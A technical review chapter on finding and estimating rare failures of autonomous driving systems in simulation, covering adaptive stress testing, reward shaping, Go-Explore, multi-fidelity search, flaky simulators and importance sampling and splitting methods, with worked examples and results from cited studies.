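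Adding a distance term at every step could change which scenario the search prefers. If each step carried a penalty for the current distance, a collision at step 60 would accumulate about twice as many penalties as one at step 30, and could score lower despite being more likely. A bonus for every step towards the car would have a different fault, because a pedestrian could collect it repeatedly by stepping back and forth.

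Potential-based shaping avoids both problems. It adds the reduction in distance during each step, which is negative when the pedestrian moves away. Over a whole run, the intermediate distances cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left[d(s_t) - d(s_{t+1})\right] = d(s_1) - d(s_T)$$

All runs start at the same distance $d(s_1)$, so if every collision ends at distance zero, every collision receives the same bonus and their order stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result, in which the extra reward is the change in any function of the state, called a potential. Here, the potential is the negative of the distance.

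*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) added this term to adaptive stress testing, measuring the distance between the centres of the two road users. In the earlier example, that distance was 2.5 metres in a head-on collision and 1.15 metres in a collision with the side of the car. The side collision therefore receives a bonus 1.35 higher, which could determine which of two similarly likely failures scores higher. Setting the distance to zero in every collision would remove this bias.

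Moss and colleagues compared the two rewards in six simple traffic scenarios, using tree search with five random seeds and 1,000 runs per search. Shaping did not change the share of failing runs at a crossing intersection. It raised the share slightly in four other scenarios, such as from 9.3% to 10.1% when merging onto a highway, and lowered it from 74% to 70% at a crosswalk. Moss and colleagues took this as a sign that shaping can generally help, but the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

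A likely reason for the small effect is that the original reward already included the final distance. If tree search plays each run to its end, shaping only doubles the weight of the final distance and adds the same $d(s_t)$ to every option at a given point. A method that learns from each step's reward might gain more from shaping.

### The 2018 crosswalk experiment

In the crosswalk experiment introduced earlier, Koren and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the disturbances. One was Monte Carlo tree search, which the aircraft tests had used. It keeps a tree of the disturbances it has tried, and at each state $s$ in the tree it chooses the disturbance $x$ that maximises

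$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the estimated total reward after choosing $x$, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the state, and $N(s,x)$ counts how often the search has tried $x$ there. Suppose after 100 visits, "walk on" has an estimate of 0.6 from 90 tries and "stop" has 0.5 from 10 tries. With $c = 0.5$, "walk on" scores 0.71 and "stop" scores 0.84, so the search tries "stop" again. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new disturbance, finishes the run with random ones, and uses the result to update the estimates along the path. Because disturbances are continuous, the search limits how quickly it adds new ones.

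The other method was deep reinforcement learning. A neural network receives the current situation and outputs a normal distribution, from which the search draws the next disturbance. After a batch of runs, training makes the disturbances that led to better results more likely. This requires gradients of the search's own network but not of the car's software.

Both methods used a reward that penalized a safe run by 10,000, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end of the run. The table gives the number of simulation steps and the total reward of the failure found. It also gives the reward that the tree search's failure would have had without sensor noise.

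| Pedestrians | Tree search: steps | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without noise | Deep learning: steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from lane centre | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One, starting 4 m from lane centre | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

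Koren and colleagues concluded that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps. That is true of the first and third rows, where it needed 0.16% and 0.06%, but in the second row it needed 43%.

The step counts also measure different things. For tree search, Koren and colleagues averaged the steps to the first collision over 100 searches, then multiplied by 100 to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. A single search therefore took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps on average in the three rows. In the second row, tree search reached a first collision in far fewer steps than deep learning took to finish, but it still needed more steps in the other two.

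Deep learning found failures with higher rewards, but these were not necessarily more likely. The experiment replaced the log-probability with $-\log(1 + M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a disturbance is from the average one. For normally distributed disturbances, the log-probability falls with $M^2/2$ instead. One disturbance with $M = 4$ lowers the experiment's reward by 1.6, while four disturbances with $M = 1$ lower it by 2.8, even though the four are about 400 times as likely. This reward therefore penalizes small disturbances heavily, which put tree search at a disadvantage because it drew its disturbances from random seeds and could not reduce the sensor noise to exactly zero.

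### Simulator state and the choice of method

The neural network received the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car at every step, while tree search had only the list of seeds it had used. The results therefore do not show how much of deep learning's advantage came from the method and how much came from access to the simulator's state.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed this difference by replacing the network with a recurrent one, which keeps a memory of its earlier disturbances and needs no information about the simulator's state. They ran each method from 32 starting conditions with different positions and speeds for the car and the pedestrian, and again included the final distance in the reward.

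The recurrent network found collisions from 30 of the 32 starting conditions, compared with 29 for the network that saw the state and 21 for tree search. Its best failure scored −125.5, compared with −139.4 and −145.8 for the other two methods. Access to the state therefore does not seem to explain why deep learning succeeded at finding collisions. Tree search had the best average reward over the collisions it found (−193, compared with −230 and −236), but it may have missed the harder cases that lowered the networks' averages.

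In 2021, Moss and colleagues tested whether the distance could replace the simulator's state. In a scenario where a vehicle stops on a highway, they trained one network on the positions, headings and speeds of both vehicles and another on the current distance alone. The distance was almost as useful as the full state in this scenario, since 99.0% of runs ended in failure with the full state and 97.3% with the distance.

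Tree search alone made the car fail in 7.5% of runs. When it finished its runs with the distance-trained network instead of random disturbances, the figure rose to 99.1%. However, the most likely failure it found was no more likely than before, and the comparison gave ordinary tree search no extra runs to make up for those spent on training the network. Distance to the other vehicle is also more informative in a simple highway scene than it would be at an intersection with many road users.

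### Searching without the distance

For their 2020 experiment, Koren and Kochenderfer adapted Go-Explore, a method that had set records on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to complete several tasks before earning any reward. Go-Explore keeps a pool of points it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there with random actions. It tends to choose points that have led to high rewards or that it has rarely visited.

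The original method identifies each point by the state of the game. Koren and Kochenderfer used only the step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance, so their search needed no access to the simulator's state. To return to a point, it replayed the disturbances that led there. This labelling is coarse, because two histories that put a pedestrian in different places at step 30 count as the same point if their latest disturbances were similar, and the search keeps only one of them.

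They compared three methods on a crosswalk, with 100 iterations for each:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final distance in reward | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian's start, from lane centre | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Time steps | 50 of 0.1 s | 50 of 0.1 s | 100 of 0.05 s |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Failure found | None found | None found |
| Tree search | Failure found | Failure found | None found |
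| Go-Explore | Failure found | Failure found | Failure found |

In the easy case, deep reinforcement learning found a more likely failure than tree search or Go-Explore did. In the medium case, tree search found a more likely failure than Go-Explore did. Only Go-Explore found a failure in the hard case, which covers the same five seconds but requires twice as many decisions.

The results show that a search can find failures without a distance if it explores widely enough. They are weaker evidence that the missing distance caused deep learning to fail, because the pedestrian's starting position also changed between the easy and medium cases. In the easy case, the car hits a pedestrian whose movement exactly matches the model's average behaviour, so rewards for likely behaviour lead towards the collision with or without the distance. The experiment did not include a run of the medium case with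 the distance, which would have separated the two effects.

### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

After a search finds a failure, the backward algorithm can use it to make the next search easier. Suppose a recorded run ends in a collision at step 50. The algorithm starts training a neural network from step 40 of that run, where the network has only ten disturbances left to choose and collisions are easy to find. The algorithm then moves the starting point back to step 36, step 32 and so on, until the network can cause a collision from the beginning. Because the network tries variations of the recorded run, it may find a more likely failure. In the Go-Explore experiment, this second stage improved the failures found by all three methods.

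*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses the algorithm to transfer failures from a fast, low-fidelity simulator to a slow, high-fidelity one. A failure in the low-fidelity simulator may not recur exactly in the high-fidelity one, but a real failure may be close to it. If the algorithm finds no failure from five starting points in a row, it rejects the original failure as an error of the low-fidelity simulator. It often rejects these errors early, when the runs are still short.

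The researchers tested this with crosswalk simulators that differed in one respect at a time, then with DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed industrial simulator. The table shows how many simulation steps each search took to find a failure. The backward algorithm started either with a new network or, where possible, with the one already trained in the simulator that needed less compute.

| Difference in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Costly steps, new network | Costly steps, trained network | Costly steps, direct search |
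|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| No simulated lidar perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | — | 135,000 |
| Simple simulator instead of DriveSim | 265,450 | 4,060 | — | Not tested |

The paper reports that the method needed 4.7% to 44.1% as many high-fidelity steps as a direct search, but these percentages leave out the low-fidelity steps. Without the measurement filter, the search with a trained network saved 42,050 high-fidelity steps and used 112,000 low-fidelity ones. It saved computation only if a low-fidelity step took less than 38% as long as a high-fidelity one. The simplified simulator that Sorokin and colleagues used for a crossing pedestrian was 1.8 times faster than CARLA, so each step took about 56%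 as long. At that ratio, this search would have taken more computation than a direct one. In the lidar case, it would have saved computation even if both simulators had run at the same speed.

The 4,060 steps in DriveSim took ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours, but the experiment did not include one for comparison. The car also used the same simple driver model as in the other experiments, so the result shows that the method can run on an industrial simulator but doesn't show that it can find failures in a complete driving stack.

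Starting with the trained network was faster in all three cases that can be compared in the table. But Koren and colleagues also saw cases where the trained network found no failure and a new one did, possibly because the trained network had come to try too narrow a range of disturbances. They recommend trying the trained network first, then a new one if it finds no failure.

The saving is smaller if the simulator cannot restart mid-run and has to replay the recorded disturbances each time. The method is also unlikely to find a failure that has no counterpart in the low-fidelity simulator. Koren and colleagues accept this bias when searching for one likely failure, but warn that it could cause a serious underestimate of the failure probability.

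### Reusing parts of earlier simulations

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, March 2026) presents another way to save simulation steps, called meta-planning. Meta-planning keeps a tree of complete scenarios. To extend the tree, it picks a scenario it has already run, changes part of it, and simulates only from the moment the car's sensors would first detect the change.

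Suppose the pedestrian at the crosswalk steps out after 5 seconds in one run and after 5.5 in another. If the pedestrian stands still until then, the two runs are identical for the first 5 seconds, and the second simulation can start from the 5-second mark. This requires a record of what the sensors registered and a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so a tester who receives only one number per run cannot do it.

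To find where the runs diverge, the method goes through the car's recorded positions, generates the sensor reading at each one in the changed scenario, and compares it with the original reading. It does this without running the driving software or simulating the vehicle dynamics. This would save less computation in a simulator that spends most of its time rendering camera images.

Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that a neural network steered along a winding track. The search had to place three round obstacles so that the car would crash into one or leave the track. The distance to failure was the smallest gap between the car and an obstacle or the edge of the track. The table gives the number of control steps each method simulated before it found a failure, averaged over 20 searches.

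| Method | Uses the distance | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | No | 3,009 | 11,564 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | Yes | 3,457 | 12,586 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Yes | 2,199 | 7,901 | 14,411 |
| Meta-planning, random choice | No | 3,354 | 6,537 | 12,673 |
| Meta-planning, smallest distance | Yes | 2,509 | 5,503 | 10,372 |
| Meta-planning, distance and exploration | Yes | 1,766 | 4,703 | 7,518 |

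On the two longer tracks, meta-planning without the distance needed fewer steps than the genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation needed with it, partly because its simulations were shorter. On the long track, it averaged 64 control steps per scenario, compared with 91 for random placement. It tried more scenarios than Bayesian optimisation (197 against 156) but simulated fewer steps in total.

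The two versions differed only in whether they chose the next scenario at random or by the smallest distance, so comparing them gives the closest measure of what the distance contributes. Choosing by distance reduced the number of steps by 25% on the short track, 16% on the medium one and 18% on the long one. The genetic algorithm used the same distance but did worse than random placement on the short and medium tracks, so the benefit depends heavily on the search method.

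The last version in the table chose the scenario with the smallest distance only 80% of the time. Otherwise, it drew a random arrangement of obstacles and extended the scenario in the tree most similar to it. This cut the number of steps by a further 30%, 15% and 28%. Elimelech and colleagues included this exploration to keep the search from getting stuck.

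## When a smaller distance does not lead to a failure

All the guided searches described so far assume that scenarios with smaller distances to failure lie nearer to failing ones. "Nearer" here means nearer on the map of scenarios, where one step might be a pedestrian setting off slightly later, whereas the distance to failure is usually a gap in metres in the simulated world. In the earlier example of a car that never recognised the pedestrian, the two were related, because a small change in the pedestrian's timing changed the gap only slightly. This may not hold when the driving stack reacts to pedestrians.

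### The car always stops early

Suppose the stack at the crosswalk now recognises every pedestrian and brakes at 3 metres per second squared to stop five metres short of them. The tester considers pedestrians who step out between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds into the run and walk at 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second. The car has time to stop for all of them, and each one then crosses in front of it, so every safe run has a distance of 5.0 metres. But in 0.1% of these scenarios, a fault in the tracking software makes the stack lose track of the pedestrian, and the car drives off and hits them.

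Random search has about a 30% chance of finding this fault in 360 runs, and guided methods do little better. Simulated annealing accepts every move because the distance never increases, so it moves at random. A genetic algorithm selects its parents at random. Bayesian optimisation predicts 5.0 metres everywhere, so it tests the scenarios where its prediction is most uncertain, which spreads its runs evenly over the map. This avoids testing the same small region twice and raises the chance to about 36%.

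Other searches can get the same benefit by rewarding novelty. For example, they can minimise

$$d(x) - \lambda \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

where the $x_i$ are the scenarios already run and $\lambda$ sets the value of being different from them. The tester chose all these scenarios, so the bonus needs no extra information from the simulator. It becomes less useful in long scenarios, because with 600 numbers to choose, almost every new scenario is far from all the earlier ones. Some tools reward new behaviour instead. Naziri and Stocco describe one by Cheng and colleagues that sorts runs into groups with similar driving behaviour, but this requires more than one number per run. Go-Explore, which prefers points it has rarely visited, is another method of this kind.

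### Learning from weaker versions

A pass-or-fail verdict is the extreme case of a flat distance. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) guided a search with only this verdict. They tested systems that learn by trial and error, which fail often at the start of training and rarely at the end. They used records from training to teach a neural network to predict how likely a system was to fail, given its stage of training and its starting situation. To test the finished system, they drew many situations at random, ran the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the system failed.

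In one experiment, a car had to drive around randomly shaped tracks in the TORCS racing simulator without hitting a wall. Across five trained drivers, the method needed a median of 5 runs to find a crash, while random testing needed 1,000. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, the medians were 33 and 110,000. The saving in time was smaller. In the driving experiment, the method found a crash in 1.1 minutes after five minutes of training the predictor, while random testing took 2.7 hours, so the method was 27 times as fast overall.

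Uesato and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified formula for the chance that version $\theta$ of a system fails in situation $x$:

$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\, h(\theta)$$

Here $g$ is the difficulty of the situation and $h$ is the weakness of the version. Suppose an early version of the crosswalk stack hit 10% of pedestrians. In 360 runs it would produce about 36 collisions that can be used to learn $g$, while the final version would most likely produce none. The predictor's estimate of $h$ for the final version may be far off, but this error does not affect the search because it multiplies every prediction by the same factor.

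The method depends on weaker versions failing in related ways. If the tracking fault came with the latest software update, failures in earlier versions would not help find it. Rerunning the situations in which earlier versions failed is not enough. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs, and for one of the five systems none of the old situations caused a failure. The method also needs records of earlier versions, which an outside assessor may not have.

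### Harmless closeness in the next lane

Suppose the crosswalk scenario includes an oncoming car. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and both cars are 1.8 metres wide, so if each keeps to the middle of its lane, they pass with 1.7 metres between them. The tester may also move the oncoming car up to 0.6 metres towards the centre line, which reduces the gap to 1.1 metres. Both cars are still in their lanes, and nothing dangerous has happened.

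If the distance to failure is the smallest gap to any road user, a search will quickly find this 1.1-metre pass and stay there. Runs in which the car stops 5, 3 or 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian all score 1.1, so the search cannot distinguish them, even though the 1.5-metre stop is closest to a collision. As in the scale problem, the pedestrian affects the score only when the gap to them falls below 1.1 metres.

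Naziri and Stocco compared proximity with a forecast of risk. Their tool, Foresee, picked moments from a safe run and cut a clip of about ten seconds around each one. It then ran four variations of each clip, replacing the nearest road user with a different model or giving that road user a random steering angle.

The proximity version used the first four moments on each route when another vehicle came within 10 metres or a pedestrian came within 50 metres. The full version started from the same set of moments and checked whether the other road user's path crossed the car's. If the paths did not cross, the tool slightly altered the car's speed and turning rate and checked whether any altered path came within two metres of the other road user. It then used the four moments with the highest risk.

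The table shows averages over three repetitions for two learned driving systems, with a version that picked moments at random for comparison.

| Driving system | Choice of moments | Runs | Collisions | Collisions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Random | 1,116 | 33 | 2.9 |
| InterFuser | Proximity | 1,340 | 30 | 2.2 |
| InterFuser | Forecast risk | 1,096 | 93 | 8.5 |
| Transfuser | Random | 695 | 21 | 3.0 |
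| Transfuser | Proximity | 1,536 | 34 | 2.2 |
| Transfuser | Forecast risk | 716 | 28 | 3.9 |

Per run, proximity did slightly worse than random choice on both systems. On Transfuser, it found the most collisions in total but used more than twice as many runs as the forecast. When each version could use only two moments per route, the forecast found more collisions on Transfuser as well (22 against 17).

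The forecast also discarded some real dangers. In the three Transfuser scenarios at junctions, proximity found 18 collisions and the forecast found 2. The forecast picked far fewer moments there (64 against 188), but it also found fewer collisions per run.

These results show that being near another road user is a poor predictor of failure. The proximity version selected moments in the order they occurred, not ranked by gap, so the results do not show how well choosing the smallest gaps would have worked.

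### Adding the closing rate

A tester who receives the distance at every step can also calculate how quickly it is shrinking, $r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$. This closing rate is about zero at the smallest gap when an oncoming car passes in the next lane, but it is still positive just before a collision.

Moss (2021), in *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, used this idea in a student project at Stanford. A simple driver model approached a stopped vehicle on a highway, and adaptive stress testing controlled the sensor noise. After 1,000 runs, Moss took the closing rate and distance at the end of each run, $z = [r, d]$, and fitted one normal distribution to the safe runs and another to the failures. Later searches received an additional reward:

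$$\delta(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0) + \log|\Sigma_0| - (z-\mu_1)^\top \Sigma_1^{-1} (z-\mu_1) - \log|\Sigma_1|$$

The mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ describe the safe runs, and $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ describe the failing runs. The reward is positive when a run looks more like the failing runs than the safe ones.

With strong sensor noise, the share of failing runs rose from 14% to 64%. With weaker noise, it rose from 0.4% to 13%, even though the predictor had learned from only three failures. But the standard deviation across ten random seeds was 14 percentage points with the weaker noise, so that improvement was unreliable. The scenario also had only one other vehicle, so the experiment did not test whether the predictor can ignore close passes that do not lead to a failure.

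### Perception loses the pedestrian

In the next example, the tester can vary fog density from 0 to 100%. The stack stops the car five metres short of the pedestrian whenever its perception module detects them. At 0, 20, 40 and 59% fog, detection works and the distance is 5.0 metres. At 60%, detection fails, and the car drives on at 11.17 metres per second and hits the pedestrian. The tester cannot tell from the distance that a failure is near, because the car behaves the same way until detection fails.

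The failing region is large here, so random search finds a collision after 2.5 runs on average. A search that starts at 20% fog and typically changes it by 5 percentage points has no slope to follow and will need well over a hundred runs on average. Restarting the search from a random fog density after every few runs without progress helps, because there is a 92% chance that at least one of its first five starting points is in the failing region. When the failing region is tiny, a restart is no more likely to hit it than any other random run.

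Minimising the distance can also lead a search away from failures. If the car slows down in fog, it may stop six metres short instead of five at 59% fog, and the search will move towards clear weather. Naziri and Stocco observed that both of their learned driving systems drove more slowly in heavy weather. This helped them avoid frontal collisions, but the tests still produced 46 new collisions, 8 of them with pedestrians.

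Naziri and Stocco also found that moments with a comfortable margin can be close to a failure. They trained classifiers to predict which encounters in safe runs would lead to a collision once Foresee varied them. In one scenario, the classifier linked collisions to encounters in which the other road user was more than 150 metres away and the time to collision was above 1,482 seconds. However, only 12% to 41% of the encounters the classifiers flagged led to a collision. Foresee's changes were also not always small, since the random steering angle could be any value the simulator accepts.

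A simulator without perception errors cannot reproduce failures that depend on them. In the cut-in scenario of Sorokin and colleagues, guided searches in the simplified simulator found no confirmed failures in an average of 612 runs, while searches in the detailed simulator found many in about half that number. The simplified simulator also used simpler vehicle dynamics, so perception may explain only part of the difference.

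The perception module's confidence that it has detected a pedestrian could provide the missing slope. It might fall gradually from 0.9 in clear air to just below the detection threshold at 60% fog, and a search could follow that decline. But this signal is inside the driving stack, where a black-box tester cannot access it.

### The same scenario with different distances

Simulators may return different distances when a tester repeats a scenario. Suppose the car normally stops 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian in scenario X, but in one run out of five a timing effect makes it brake one simulation step later. It then travels 1.7 metres further than usual and hits the pedestrian. In scenario Y, the car always stops 1.2 metres short. If the search runs each scenario once, it will rank Y as closer to failure 80% of the time, even though only X can fail.

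Repeating each scenario helps only if the tester combines the results suitably. The average distance is 1.2 metres in both scenarios, so averaging does not separate them. Taking the smallest distance does, because ten runs of X have an 89% chance of including a collision. But the smallest distance tends to decrease as the number of runs grows, so a search should repeat every scenario equally often before comparing them this way.

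Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common such variation is. They ran each of 1,000 random scenarios ten times, but used only 100 scenarios for the slowest driving system. They fixed the random seeds they could control and ran the simulators step by step to reduce timing effects. A run failed if the car came within half a metre of another vehicle. The table shows how often the verdict changed between repeats.

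| Simulator | Driving system | Scenarios with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in controller | 6.6% |
| CARLA | Pylot (modular) | 6.4% |
| CARLA | Transfuser (end-to-end) | 4% |
| BeamNG | Built-in driver | 74% |

The distance can vary a lot without changing the verdict. With CARLA's built-in controller, the largest difference between repeats of one scenario was 1.79 on a scale with a range of 2. In 23% of scenarios, the difference was more than 40% of that maximum.

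Some testers discard scenarios with inconsistent results, but this can discard real failures. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 such scenarios from CARLA and found only one that broke the laws of physics, where the street disappeared from under the car. In nine others, the car hit another vehicle in some runs of the same scenario and avoided it in the rest.

### The cost of repeated runs

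Amini and colleagues also compared two random searches of 1,000 scenarios each. One ran each scenario ten times, for 10,000 simulations, and the other ran each scenario once. With Pylot, the search with repeats found 66 failing scenarios and the search without them found 19. With BeamNG, the numbers were 744 and 712. At the same rate, running 10,000 different scenarios once each would have found about 190 failing scenarios with Pylot. Repeats are therefore a poor way to find more failing scenarios, though they help to compare scenarios and to check whether a failure happens again.

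With CARLA's built-in controller, repeated runs found 645 failing scenarios and single runs found none. Chance cannot plausibly explain the zero. If 645 out of 1,000 scenarios failed at least once in ten runs, at least 6.45% of all runs failed, so a thousand single runs should have produced about 64 failures or more.

To save simulations, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which scenarios would give distances that varied between runs. The search ran each scenario once and repeated it only as long as the classifiers predicted variation, up to ten runs. For Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations instead of 10,000. The smallest distances it found were lower than those from single runs, but not as low as those from ten runs per scenario. Training required data from 1,000 scenarios run ten times each, so the method saves simulations overall only from the second search onwards. That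 can still be worthwhile, because one Pylot run took 5.6 minutes, so 10,000 runs take about 39 days on one machine.

### Guided search against random search

Published comparisons mostly favour guided search, but the margin varies widely. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) reports that PAFOT, a tool that tries small variations near high-risk cases, performed better in CARLA than random testing and AV-Fuzzer, which uses a genetic algorithm. However, black-box methods barely outperformed random search in the KING experiments, and a genetic algorithm did worse than random placement on two of the three winding tracks.

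How much guidance helps also depends on the system under test. Foresee found 187% more collisions than random choice on InterFuser but only 37% more on Transfuser, where the difference was small compared with the variation between repetitions. Guidance can also miss many failures. Naziri and Stocco found 233 collisions when they tried variations around every second of the InterFuser runs, while Foresee found only about 40% as many. The exhaustive search was slower, however, finding 3.5 collisions per hour compared with Foresee's 14.6.

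Unreliable simulators make these comparisons less certain. Studies usually judge a search by how many failures it finds or the smallest distance it reaches, and Amini and colleagues showed that both can change substantially when the same random search repeats its simulations. A fair comparison should give each method the same number of simulations, counting repeats, and confirm failures in the same way.

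A tester usually cannot know in advance whether the distance will mislead the search, so one safeguard is to give half of the runs to random search. Finding the first failure then takes on average at most about twice as many runs as random search alone, however misleading the distance is. Uesato and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for estimating the failure probability, where a poor predictor can otherwise make a system look safer than it is.

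## Estimating how often the system fails

Estimating the failure probability requires counting the safe runs as well as the failures, whereas a search can stop at its first failure. The simplest method, plain sampling, draws scenarios from the traffic model $p(x)$, runs them, and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. It uses only the sign of each distance to failure. Using the full value lets the tester study rare failures through more common events. When collisions are too rare to count, the tester can count how often the car comes within six metres of a pedestrian, and how many of those encounters come within four.

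### The cost of plain sampling

Each run fails with probability $P$ and is safe otherwise, so its outcome has a variance of $P(1-P)$. The average of $N$ independent runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$. Dividing by $P$ gives the relative error $\epsilon$, which we can solve for the number of runs:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{N P}} \qquad \Longrightarrow \qquad N = \frac{1-P}{P\,\epsilon^2}$$

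For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and a relative error of 10%, $N$ is $0.9999 / (0.0001 \times 0.01)$, or about a million runs, of which about 100 fail. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so 10% accuracy takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates rare failures of AI models, likewise gives a figure of about ten million runs for a probability of 1 in 100,000. At 30 seconds per CARLA run, ten million runs would take one machine more than nine years.

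### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution $q(x)$, under which failures are more common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{d(x_i) \leq 0\}\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the car at the crosswalk hits only pedestrians who step out during a short dangerous window. In real traffic, 1% of pedestrians step out during that window and the car hits 1% of them, so the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. If a tester draws half of the pedestrians from the window, 0.5% of runs end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, and 0.5% times 0.02 is again 1 in 10,000. The estimate reaches a relative error of 10% after about 20,000 runs instead of a million.

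The gain depends on knowing where the failures are. If the tester draws 99.9% of pedestrians from the window, each pedestrian outside it has a weight of 990. Only about 20 of 20,000 runs test such pedestrians, so the tester will usually miss any failures among them. A single collision there would raise the estimate to about 5%, which is 500 times too high. Drawing half of the runs from the traffic model, as Uesato and colleagues recommended, prevents this by keeping every weight at or below 2. The estimate then needs at most about twice as many runs as plain sampling.

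The ideal $q(x)$ would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in real traffic. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give it exactly. Constructing this $q(x)$ requires already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods can only approximate the ideal distribution.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method uses the distance to move the sampling distribution towards failures over several rounds. Each round draws scenarios from the current distribution, which is the traffic model at first, and runs them. It then fits a new distribution to the runs with the smallest distances, usually between 1% and 20% of the total. The fit weights each scenario by $p(x)/q(x)$, so scenarios that are likely in real traffic count for more. CMA-ES also refits a distribution to its best candidates, but doesn't weight them by how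 likely they are. After the last round, the tester draws a fresh sample from the learned distribution and calculates the importance sampling estimate.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the method to two learned driving systems on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other vehicles. They measured distance to failure as the smallest time to collision during a run. For the first system, the rarest event they measured was a time to collision below 0.14 seconds, which occurred in about 1 in 80,000 runs. With 100,000 runs each, the standard error was 8.9 in a million for the cross-entropy estimate and 14.1 in a million for plain sampling. Across thresholds, they report a variance 2 to 16 times lower than with plain sampling.

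This comparison leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to learn the distribution. Judging by the researchers' baseline of 1.3 million plain runs, 600,000 plain runs would have had a standard error of about 4.6 in a million, roughly half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The method did better on the second system, which drove from camera images and took 15 times longer to simulate. Learning took 20,000 runs there, and the final 50,000 gave a standard error of 1.8 in 100,000 for the rarest event, compared with 4.6 in 100,000 for plain sampling.

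The choice of distance also affected which events the estimate counted. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car and ended each run at impact. A sideswipe produced a smaller value than a front or rear collision because a car's sides are closer to its centre. At low thresholds, the dangerous events often included sideswipes, so those estimates are not probabilities of collisions in general.

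### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting needs no formula for the sampling distribution. It writes the failure probability as a product of larger probabilities, using a series of decreasing distances $L_1 > L_2 > \ldots > L_K = 0$ called levels:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\left(d(x) \leq L_k \mid d(x) \leq L_{k-1}\right), \qquad L_0 = \infty$$

The method chooses the levels as it goes. If it discards half of the scenarios at each level, it works like this:

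1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the traffic model, run them and record their distances.
2. Set the level at the median distance, for example 6 metres. The estimated probability of getting below it is one half.
3. Discard the 500 scenarios above the level and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
4. Change each copy in several small random steps, keeping its distance below the level.
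5. Return to step 2 with the new set of 1,000. When the median reaches zero, multiply the halves so far by the share of the current set that fails.

Step 4 uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution by changing earlier samples. Suppose a copied pedestrian came within 3.2 metres of the car, and the proposed change makes the pedestrian step out 0.1 seconds later. If the new run's distance is above 6 metres, the copy keeps its old values. If it is below, the copy accepts the change with probability

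$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x_{\text{new}})}{p(x_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

Simulated annealing uses the size of the distance to decide whether to accept a change. Splitting uses the distance only to check that the changed copy is still below the level, then accepts the change with a probability set by the traffic model. For example, a change that makes the pedestrian's behavior 20% less likely has an 80% chance of acceptance. If the copies take enough steps, they therefore spread out below the level in the same proportions as real traffic would.

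For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the number of halvings is

$$\frac{\ln 0.0001}{\ln 0.5} = 13.3$$

Thirteen halvings reduce the probability to 1 in 8,192. About 82% of the remaining scenarios are failures, so the estimated probability of failure is about 1 in 10,000.

If each copy takes ten steps and each step requires one run, the procedure takes $1{,}000 + 13 \times 500 \times 10 = 66{,}000$ runs. In the ideal case, where the copies are independent of one another, each halving adds $1/1{,}000$ to the squared relative error, and the final error is about 11.5%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 87,000 runs, compared with a million for plain sampling. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, the same calculation gives about 190,000 runs, compared with 100 million.

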